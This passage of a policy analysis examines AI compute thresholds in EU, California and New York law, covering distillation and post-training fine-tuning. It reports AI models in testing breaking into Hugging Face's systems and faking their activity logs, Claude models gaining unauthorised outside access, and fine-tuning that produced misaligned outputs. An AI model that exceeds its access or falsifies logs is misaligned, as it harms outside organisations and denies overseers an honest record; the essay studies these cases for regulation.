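Counting all of the teacher's training compute in the student's total would make the total a poor guide to capability, which is the reason for measuring compute. In the example, the student would have a larger total than its teacher, although it is presumably the weaker model, and ten students of one teacher would each be assigned the same 1.2 × 10^26. A rule could instead cover any student whose teacher is covered. That would avoid the inflated totals, but it would also cover very small students, and a company that buys another firm's outputs may not know how much compute was used to train the model that produced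 them.

That last problem already affects the annex. A company that buys text from a closed model knows what it paid but usually not the model's size, so it cannot directly apply the forward-pass formula. The consultation draft would have let it use a reasonable estimate. The final annex relies on the general 30% margin, which is hard to meet without knowing the number of active parameters. Casper and colleagues propose estimating the compute from market prices, which they compare to "fair value" estimates of assets in financial accounting. They also propose a separate cost threshold, since the price a developer paid for outputs is easier to audit than the operations used to produce them.

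### The same dispute in bank capital

Bank capital rules have long depended on what is counted. The EU annex in effect applies conversion factors like those of Basel I. It counts 100% of the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but none of the compute used to generate public synthetic data or to train a teacher model. There is a sensible reason to exclude public synthetic text, which is hard to trace. Basel I also had a sensible reason for its zero factor on 364-day lending commitments, but the rule failed once banks set up conduits that relied on it.

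Bank rules give riskier assets more weight, whereas a training compute total counts every FLOP equally, whatever it was used for. Epoch AI shows why this is a weakness. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a test of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. The extra training behind o1 probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and the same compute spent on more pre-training would have made almost no difference. It is not certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and some of the gain came from letting the model think for longer.

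Epoch AI reports that researchers poorly understand how much each kind of training contributes, which is one reason for caution about giving each kind its own weight. Shadow banking conduits are another, because a regulator who sees only the official, weighted total can miss the arrangement that made it small.

For AI, this favours the itemised reports that Casper and colleagues recommend. A developer would list the compute for each activity and give its reasons for any exclusion or estimate. A regulator could then recalculate the total under a different rule. In the student's case, the regulator would see 2 × 10^25 FLOP of text generation whether or not that text was public.

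### Who can check the total

For now, regulators depend largely on what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to verify compute, found that none of the regimes it examined had an independent technical way to check a reported figure or confirm that a developer had disclosed every relevant run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, likewise treats both declared and undeclared runs as a verification problem.

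A cloud company's records can help an inspector check a declared run, without any knowledge of the model beyond the number format used to train it. At the 16-bit peak speed given above, 16,000 H100 chips running for 66 days could perform at most 9.0 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold. The same chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the ceiling for 8-bit training would be 1.8 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. The EU annex counts an operation equally at any precision, and California makes no distinction either.

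Compute used to generate synthetic data is harder to check, because a teacher model does much the same computation when it generates training text as when it answers customers. The EU counts a forward pass if its output trains another model but not if the output goes to a user, so an inspector has to find out where the text went. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed existing compute thresholds and found none that attaches a duty to inference compute. Public estimates do not supply the missing figure either. Epoch AI leaves synthetic data generation out of its training totals and would put the student model at 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

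The EU expects a provider to estimate a model's cumulative training compute before starting its large pre-training run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it made the estimate. If the estimate is lower, the provider should keep monitoring compute throughout the model's life. In either case, the Commission expects the provider to document its assumptions, method and uncertainty.

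The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a provider fails to notify it as required, the Commission can place the model in the upper tier on its own initiative.

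California requires much less. SB 53 does not require a frontier developer to give a compute figure in the report it publishes at release, and does not specifically require it to keep the calculation. The law's five-year retention rule applies only to information that a developer redacts from a published document. A company that puts its own total at 9.5 × 10^25 does not have to tell the state how it reached that number.

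## Powerful models below the compute line in 2026

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. California, New York and Illinois all use 10^26 FLOP as their threshold, so they do not count these models as frontier models.

McCandlish gave no total for any model and did not explain how Anthropic counts. The counting method could change whether a model falls below the line, because compute spent on private synthetic data counts toward the EU total but probably not toward California's. A model at 8 × 10^25 on a narrow count could be well over 10^26 on a wide one. Without totals, it is also unclear how far below the line a model is. A slightly longer training run would have brought a model at 9 × 10^25 under state law, but a model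 at 2 × 10^25 would have needed five times the compute. The EU would presume that both belong in its upper tier.

Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer under California's SB 53. A developer qualifies with one model trained on more than 10^26 operations, and "most" suggests that at least one of Anthropic's models that year exceeded that threshold. But SB 53 requires release reports and risk assessments for particular frontier models, so a large frontier developer may owe no report on most of the models it releases.

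The statement gives no sign that developers are avoiding the law. SB 53 mainly requires them to publish information, and a lab that gave up capability to avoid reporting would lose more than it gained. Compute totals for each model would allow a better test. If developers were limiting training to stay outside the law, many models should fall just below 10^26 and few just above it, much as banks wrote promises for 364 days to keep them just under a year.

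Other capable models had fallen below the line before Anthropic's. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported outside estimates that only a few models exceeded 10^26, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major labs to cross it soon. DeepSeek's latest models were below it, yet US government tests had found them far more vulnerable than similar OpenAI and Anthropic models to hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of a model, and jailbreaking, in which an attacker gets around its safeguards. These are weaknesses in the safeguards, though, and there is no particular reason to expect a compute total to reveal them.

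### What California's law missed in July

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its part in the incident, and state officials considered that SB 53 did not require a report. Yet the law's findings, as reproduced by AGORA, state that timely reporting of critical safety incidents is essential for the authorities to learn promptly of emerging risks.

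The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told an Assembly hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The hearing's background paper, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), lists SB 53's thresholds for compute, revenue and harm, but does not identify one that the incident did not meet.

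There is little evidence that compute is the explanation, though McCandlish's statement makes it an obvious possibility. Outside analysts had already estimated that OpenAI models were above 10^26 operations in 2025, but a newer model can use less compute than its predecessor, so this does not settle the matter. A spokesperson for the emergency office cited the kind of incident rather than the size of the model, telling Mission Local that lawmakers did not design SB 53 to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity incident. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the hack. Since SB 1047 also started at 10^26 operations, he must be assuming that at least one of the models was above that threshold.

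Another explanation is that OpenAI had not released the models. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. This can be only part of the reason. One of the models was already public, according to the Assembly committee's paper, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* identifies it as GPT-5.6 Sol. SB 53 also applies to developers well before release, because it covers anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). And OpenAI's own proposal would add a new type of conduct to the law, an addition it would hardly need if release were the only problem. The new type is conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls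 and compromise its confidential information.

The definition of a reportable incident is a better explanation. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
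- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The break-in compromised computer systems but caused no reported deaths or injuries and nothing on the scale of a catastrophe, so only the deception category could plausibly apply. The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to deception, and only to tests designed to bring it out. OpenAI was measuring hacking ability, so KQED's statement that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation seems too broad. According to a report by the evaluation group METR, cited by Mission Local, the models had faked parts of their own activity logs. This looks a good deal like deceiving the developer, but whether it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk is a matter of judgement.

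That may be why the committee's chair, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is less certain than the emergency office. *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), her page introducing her bill AB 1, says it is unclear whether the incident met the reporting threshold.

The incident definition was probably enough to keep the July break-in outside the reporting duty, however much compute the models had used. California's November review of its AI safety laws is consistent with this. The official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), recommends expanding incident reporting, though it does not attribute the July gap to any particular clause. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) likewise argues that California needs to ensure that the government receives sufficient information on serious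 incidents.

A wider definition of an incident would still exclude models below the compute line. SB 53's four categories concern frontier models, so an incident involving a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would fall outside them even if somebody died. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. If those models were below 10^26, then to cover these incidents California would have to change both the incident definition and the set of models it applies to. AB 1 would make both changes. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that it would lower the compute line to 10^25. The governor's review goes further in one respect by proposing baseline standards for all AI companies.

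### How fast the compute requirement falls

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability because they find better model designs, select better data and waste less compute during training. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency and measure it by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cheaper chips don't contribute to it, because they lower the price of each operation but not the number of operations in a training run.

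A widely cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 14 months. If a capability takes C₀ operations today and the halving time is h months, then after t months it takes

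C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

For a capability that takes 10^26 operations at the start, this gives:

| Halving time | Compute needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 3.6 × 10^24 | 17 months |
| 8 months | 1.3 × 10^25 | 27 months |
| 14 months | 3.0 × 10^25 | 47 months |

On the central estimate, a capability that first appears at 2 × 10^26 operations, twice California's threshold, needs only 10^26 eight months later. A fixed threshold can therefore stop covering models with a given capability in less time than a legislature usually takes to amend a statute.

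These rates are rough. They are based on how well models predict text, not how well they can attack a computer network, and they average over a decade of uneven progress. They also end in 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. The jump in science scores from GPT-4o to o1, which probably took little extra training compute, suggests that the compute needed for some skills can fall much faster than the average.

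### A cost that firms want to cut

Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, argued in the 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that compute is the wrong trigger for regulation. Ball observes that compute is a cost, so a developer who can get the same result with less of it will do so with or without a law. Ball contrasts this with US bank regulation, which treats banks differently according to their size. Such rules create problems of their own, but firms generally want to grow, so banks tend to cross size thresholds in the normal course of business. AI developers already have a reason to reduce compute, which brings their models under a compute threshold, and the threshold gives them another reason to do so.

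One of Ball's examples is a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4, then about a year old, with roughly an eighteenth of the parameters. Parameters are an imperfect guide to compute, so the reduction in FLOP may well have been smaller, but it is fairly clear that the Cohere model used less compute.

Banks want more assets, but they also want to hold less capital against them, which is why they set up conduits. Compute is more like a bank's capital than its assets, because developers also try to use less of it. But most conduits depended on a gap in capital charges, whereas AI developers would keep looking for cheaper ways to train even if California repealed SB 53. Regulators therefore cannot bring these models back inside the regulatory perimeter by removing an incentive to leave it. In that respect, the models are more like the specialist finance companies than the conduits.

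Ball also saw a dilemma for lawmakers. If they raise the threshold with the frontier, it will cover only the largest firms, while smaller ones soon reach the same capability with less compute. If they leave it at 10^26, cheaper computing will eventually bring much of the industry under government oversight. The second prediction looks premature, because a leading company was still releasing most of its models below 10^26 more than two years later. Ball was willing to keep reporting requirements at very high levels of compute, which is close to what SB 53 imposes.

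Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that better methods do not remove the advantage of scale, because the largest developers can use the same methods in larger runs. Ball conceded that frontier developers still aim for massive scale. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the doubling time for frontier training compute at about six months. Ho and colleagues also found that growth in compute had improved performance more than better algorithms had.

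Suppose one lab keeps every training run at 9 × 10^25 operations for two years, while the industry's largest run starts at 2 × 10^26 and doubles every six months. If methods become eight times as efficient over that time, the lab's new model will match one that would have taken 7.2 × 10^26 operations at the start. It will be better than the best model of two years earlier, and California's law will not cover it. But the largest run will have grown to 3.2 × 10^27, about 36 times the lab's, and will benefit from the same improved methods.

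This reply works better for a regulator who mainly wants early warning of new abilities than for one worried about models reaching a fixed level of ability. If a model becomes dangerous once it can break into well-defended networks, for example, it makes little difference that a stronger model exists elsewhere.

McCandlish's statement is a problem even for that more modest use. On the numbers in the example, a model below 10^26 ought to be well behind the frontier by late 2026, yet some Claude models below that line advanced the frontier. Perhaps Anthropic's methods were unusually efficient, or its largest models helped to train the smaller ones. The models may also have led only at certain tasks. Figures for each model would help narrow down the explanation. The most capable model overall may still come from a very large run, but a state that monitors only models above 10^26 can no longer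 assume that each new ability will appear first in a model it monitors. The EU's line would still cover these Claude models if their totals were above 10^25, which McCandlish's statement leaves open.

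## Distillation as a route below the line

A model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP can perform nearly as well as much larger models if it learns from them. This technique, called distillation, predates chatbots, and its original form shows why a student model can need so much less training than its teacher.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network to reproduce the probabilities that a larger network, the teacher, assigns to every possible answer. Given an image of a handwritten digit, the teacher scores each possible digit and converts the scores into probabilities. Ordinary training uses only the correct answer, but the teacher's probabilities also show, for example, that a particular 2 looks a little like a 3 and hardly at all like a 7.

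A good teacher is usually so confident that the probabilities of the wrong answers are close to zero and barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them. If the teacher's score for class i is v_i, its softened probability is

p_i = exp(v_i / T) / Σ_j exp(v_j / T)

Suppose the only options are 2, 3 and 7, and the teacher scores them 10, 4 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.005%. At T = 5 they are 70%, 21% and 9%, which gives the student something to learn from. The student then minimises a weighted average of two errors:

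L = (1 − w) × T² × (−Σ_i p_i log q_i) + w × (−log r_c)

The first error is large when the student's softened probabilities, q_i, differ greatly from the teacher's. The second is the ordinary error on the correct class c, where r_c is the student's probability for that class at T = 1. A fairly low w generally worked best. The factor T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

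The teacher made 67 errors on the test images. A student network with about half as many parameters made 146 when it trained alone and 74 when it also matched the teacher, so distillation closed about nine tenths of the gap. This slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the small network trained alone without the usual protections against memorising its training data. In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's tendency to treat 3s as very rare, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's outputs, which indicated how much other digits resembled a 3. At least in this simple setting, leaving a subject out of the training material did not prevent the student from learning it.

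### Matching the teacher's text

A language model can learn in the same way, with the next token in place of the digit. But a company that sells access to its model can withhold the probabilities, so an outsider often has only the text. The student trains on that text as it would on any other. It learns less from each token than it would with the probabilities, but the text can include the teacher's reasoning, the steps it takes to reach an answer. Reasoning is among the most expensive abilities to develop, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, and a student that copies the steps gains much of that ability without the expense of developing it. A teacher can also grade a student's answers during reinforcement learning.

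The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned several existing open-weight models on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with its reasoning model R1. It published the models' scores in its January 2025 technical report on R1. Each score is the percentage of questions answered correctly on the first attempt.

| Model | Parameters | Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
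|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student | 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 32 billion | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The 32-billion-parameter student came within 10 points of R1 on all three tests. It also scored much higher than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher. The smallest student's coding score was about a quarter of R1's, and its science score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

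These students did not slip under a compute threshold that had caught their teacher. R1's base model used 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The 32-billion-parameter student started from an Alibaba model trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, or about 3.5 × 10^24. Both were below every upper-tier threshold, and the student's total was probably no smaller than the teacher's. What the student saved was the cost of learning to reason. If the 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass over them took

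6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP

or about 0.02% of the compute already spent on the student. A total that regulators use as a proxy for capability would hardly register the change.

Distillation passes on the skills that the teacher's examples exercise, if the student model is large enough to learn them. It does not reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that students made without permission are also unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is plausible, because a student whose training examples include no refusals of dangerous requests has none to copy.

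Outsiders rarely know what the newest student models trained on, so it is harder to say how close they come to their teachers. In September 2026 Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). US agencies accuse Z.AI of distillation, but the accusation does not establish how much distillation contributed to GLM-5.3's ability.

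### A developer's own student

Large developers routinely distill their own models to offer customers cheaper versions, as Anthropic acknowledges. This arrangement is the most like a conduit, because a developer can have a student do much of the teacher's work, just as a bank had a conduit hold its loans. The student has its own compute total, which excludes the teacher's compute under the likelier reading of California's law. A large frontier developer would then have to publish a summary of its risk assessment for the teacher but not for the student.

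Distillation differs from moving loans into a conduit, because the loans left the bank's balance sheet, whereas a teacher model remains covered by the rules after its developer distills it. If the student is weaker in every respect, the teacher's risk assessment gives a rough upper bound on the student's capabilities, but provides little information about its safeguards. A conduit also needed its bank's promise of support each time it sold new commercial paper, while a finished student can run without its teacher.

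### Students of another company's model

A developer can also let another company distill its model. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic bars customers from training competing systems without permission and OpenAI has a similar restriction with some exceptions. A company with permission breaks no contract. It may also have no duties under state AI law, because buying a model's outputs does not add the seller's compute or revenue to the buyer's. The seller could require safety tests of the distilled model in the licence, but SB 53 does not oblige it to.

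Most of the public dispute concerns outsiders who distill without permission. In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all accused Chinese companies of doing this (Uren, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, 2026). Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). By September, it claimed nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns, 151 million of them by Alibaba (Begeek, *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude*, 2026). That month, OpenAI said it had interrupted a campaign by Moonshot (Erard,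 *OpenAI dispara contra los creadores de Kimi por supuestamente copiar su IA*, 2026).

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They alleged that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. That would be a tiny part of a pre-training run of 10 trillion tokens, but roughly the amount in DeepSeek's 800,000 examples if they averaged 5,000 tokens each. The agencies also alleged that DeepSeek had trained R1 on data from American models and that its claims of low compute use were therefore false, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). If so, the scores in the table come from a second generation of distillation, because R1 was itself a student model.

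The accused companies have said fairly little. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered Chen and Zhang's request for comment in June, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reports that the Chinese embassy called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander".

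Moonshot responded in July to rumours that its new Kimi K3 model was a distilled copy. An executive denied this and credited K3's original design, according to 李 (2026), *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. After the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of using Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop K3, an employee pointed out that K3 had come out only 15 days after Fable, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. That is a good answer to the charge of copying, because two weeks is far too short to pre-train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but a weaker answer to a charge of late fine-tuning, which can take days. Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised K3's release, accepted that distillation could not account for its performance, according to 李.

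The scale of the exchanges does not show how much distillation contributed to Chinese models' progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason those models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Some distillation is undisputed because researchers published it. In 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model, AsiaOne reports.

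Observing what happens when access to the teacher gets harder would provide better evidence of cause. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) describes a possible case. Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but did not, and a person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. This is a single anonymous account, and new US limits on chip access threaten to delay the model further. Still, the account suggests that the teacher's outputs had been very valuable to Z.AI.

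Nothing in these accusations suggests that the companies were trying to stay below an AI safety threshold. Saving money and making up for a shortage of chips were reason enough to use distillation. Using fake accounts breaks a contract and deceives the seller, but it does not evade a compute threshold, because the company using them conceals nothing that such a rule requires it to report.

It is less clear whether unauthorised distillation breaks any other law. CyberScoop describes the US government as accusing Chinese companies of distilling illegally, while AsiaOne says distillation is not illegal. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that neither country's law defines it clearly enough for a lawsuit. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) says existing US computer-fraud and trade-secret laws are probably insufficient against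 large, state-linked campaigns. It supports H.R. 8283, a bill in Congress on the subject, but objects that the bill's definition of extraction is too broad because it relies heavily on breaches of terms of service.

### New York's distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, covered some distilled models. A model counted as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million, or if a developer had distilled it from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety* and Alston & Bird put the $5 million floor in the definition of a frontier model, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) puts it in the test for developers.

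If 10^18 operations cost $1, the $5 million floor equals 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the main threshold. A 30-billion-parameter student model trained on 10 trillion tokens would cost about $1.8 million and stay exempt, unless the cost of generating its training text also counted. Like the price test in SB 1047, the floor would have allowed more operations as computing became cheaper.

The clause would have missed many companies that distilled another developer's model. According to Alston & Bird, it bound only developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a company whose only such model was a $20 million student had no duties. The teacher also had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations, which would exclude students of most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. A model distilled from a student was apparently excluded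 too. The clause best fit a large lab distilling its own largest model, which is the case most like a bank and its conduit.

The amended law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, drops both the distillation clause and the dollar thresholds for compute, according to Cooley. Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The distillation clause required a student model to have "similar capabilities" to its teacher, in JD Supra's summary. Hochul's criticism of it is fair, because a student may match its teacher at coding and little else. But the legislature replaced the clause with California's definition instead of a clearer test. When the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, New York will have no separate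 rule for a student of a frontier model.

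## Capability added after training

A student model has its own training run, which regulators can at least measure. A company can also make a finished model more capable by fine-tuning it, using more compute on each task, or building software around it. If a company other than the developer does this work, the developer's compute total stays the same.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques for improving models after training in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement as each technique. For most techniques it was more than five times as much, and for some more than twenty times. Any fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original training. With a fivefold gain, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would match one trained with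 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the EU's upper threshold, but only on the task that the technique improves. The estimates come from published results, not new experiments.

### Europe's one-third rule

The AI Act does not settle who must comply after one company modifies another's model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The European Commission tried to fill this gap in its guidelines. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an original at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the bar is

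3.6 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Fine-tuning that uses 1% of the original compute comes to 3.6 × 10^23, about a thirty-third of the bar.

If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the bar is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 if it is not. For example, if the original took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a modifier who knows that figure has a bar of 3 × 10^24, while one who cannot work it out has a bar about 90 times lower. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute would exceed the lower bar. This problem should rarely arise with open-weight models, because their size and training data volume are often public.

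A modifier that crosses the threshold has fewer duties than the original provider. It documents only its own changes, and its copyright policy and public summary of training data only have to cover the data it added. This reduction doesn't apply to systemic-risk models. If the original model was one, the Commission presumes that the modified model is too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the duties to evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

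The European Commission set the threshold high partly because EU product law treats a product as new only after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. It also wanted most companies to be able to build on existing models without a provider's duties, and it says in its published Q&A that modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more compute. It acknowledged that few modifications may currently meet the threshold. Pinsent Masons reported on the draft version that the AI Office knew of no modification in use that would bring a modifier into the systemic-risk tier.

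The Commission also argued that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change a model's systemic risk. The provider probably cannot foresee the effects of smaller modifications either, though the argument suggests that it can. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model's answers to questions unrelated to code sometimes included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The fine-tuning data was probably a few million tokens, whereas leading models are pre-trained on trillions.

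Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, would keep the one-third test but add a "consequence scan", a short structured assessment of what could go wrong. A modifier that failed either test would become a provider. Fine-tuning on hate speech would therefore make the modifier a provider however little compute it took, while fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data usually would not. This would catch more of the dangerous cases, but the modifier would be assessing its own work and would have a reason to find no major risk, whereas someone else can check a compute figure.

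### SB 1047's $10 million test

California's vetoed SB 1047 set two thresholds for fine-tuning a covered model, 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, and a company that passed both would have become a developer in its own right. At $1 per 10^18 operations, that much compute costs $30 million, so the dollar threshold would have made no difference until compute prices fell by two thirds.

The $10 million figure also had a second use. The text in AGORA extended many of the original developer's duties to "derivatives" of its model. These included copies that someone had combined with other software. They also included copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. For an original trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the two approaches give these results:

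| Compute used for fine-tuning | Share of original | Cost at $1 per 10^18 | Responsible for the result under SB 1047 | Modifier a provider under the EU test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^24 | 1% | $2 million | Nobody, read literally | No |
| 2 × 10^25 | 10% | $20 million | Original developer | No |
| 4 × 10^25 | 20% | $40 million | Modifier | No |
| 8 × 10^25 | 40% | $80 million | Modifier | Yes |

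The first row is odd because cheap fine-tuning is by far the most common kind. The legislature partly addressed it by requiring the original developer to explain how its safety testing dealt with the risks of later modification. In the second row, the bill made the original developer responsible for another company's work, a result the EU rule avoids.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes stricter as models grow. For an original model ten times larger, SB 1047's threshold would have been 1.5% of the model's original training compute, while the EU's would still be a third.

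### Measuring the change itself

Both compute tests are indirect ways of judging how much a model has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, proposed measuring the change directly. Their study, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre published without adopting its conclusions, would have testers score the original and the modified model in four broad cognitive domains. The distance between the two models is the sum of the differences:

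d = |o₁ − m₁| + |o₂ − m₂| + |o₃ − m₃| + |o₄ − m₄|

Here o is the original model's level in a domain and m is the modified model's level. If the original's levels in four domains are 3, 4, 2 and 3, and the modified model's are 3, 5, 2 and 4, the distance is 2. The law would treat the modified model as new if the distance exceeded a threshold, which Pacchiardi and colleagues left to policymakers to set.

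Changes in the same direction add up under this measure. If one company moves a model by 1 and a second company then moves it by 1 more, it ends up 2 away from the original. A regulator who always compared a model with the original could therefore detect a large change that several companies had made in small steps.

The measure is weaker at detecting narrow changes. A model fine-tuned to be much better at one dangerous task might score almost the same on four broad scales. The scales might also miss what happened to GPT-4o in the insecure-code experiment, which changed the model's behavior more than its capabilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues considered comparing the two models' answers question by question, which detects narrow changes but depends heavily on the choice of questions. They left changes in a model's tendencies to future work.

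They also concluded that a proxy such as compute needs experiments to link it to changes in behaviour. The Commission's guidelines cite no such experiments for the one-third figure, so it is best regarded as provisional.

### More compute for each answer

Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count better prompts, tools or repeated attempts as modifications, because the model's parameters stay the same. These methods can still produce large gains. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested a DeepSeek coding model on 300 real software problems. The model solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each. When it made 250 attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 56% of the problems. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

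Automated tests identified the correct attempts in that experiment. Without an automated check, someone has to pick the right answer from 250 attempts, and much of the gain can disappear. Repeated attempts are therefore well suited to software, and probably to some kinds of hacking, since an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

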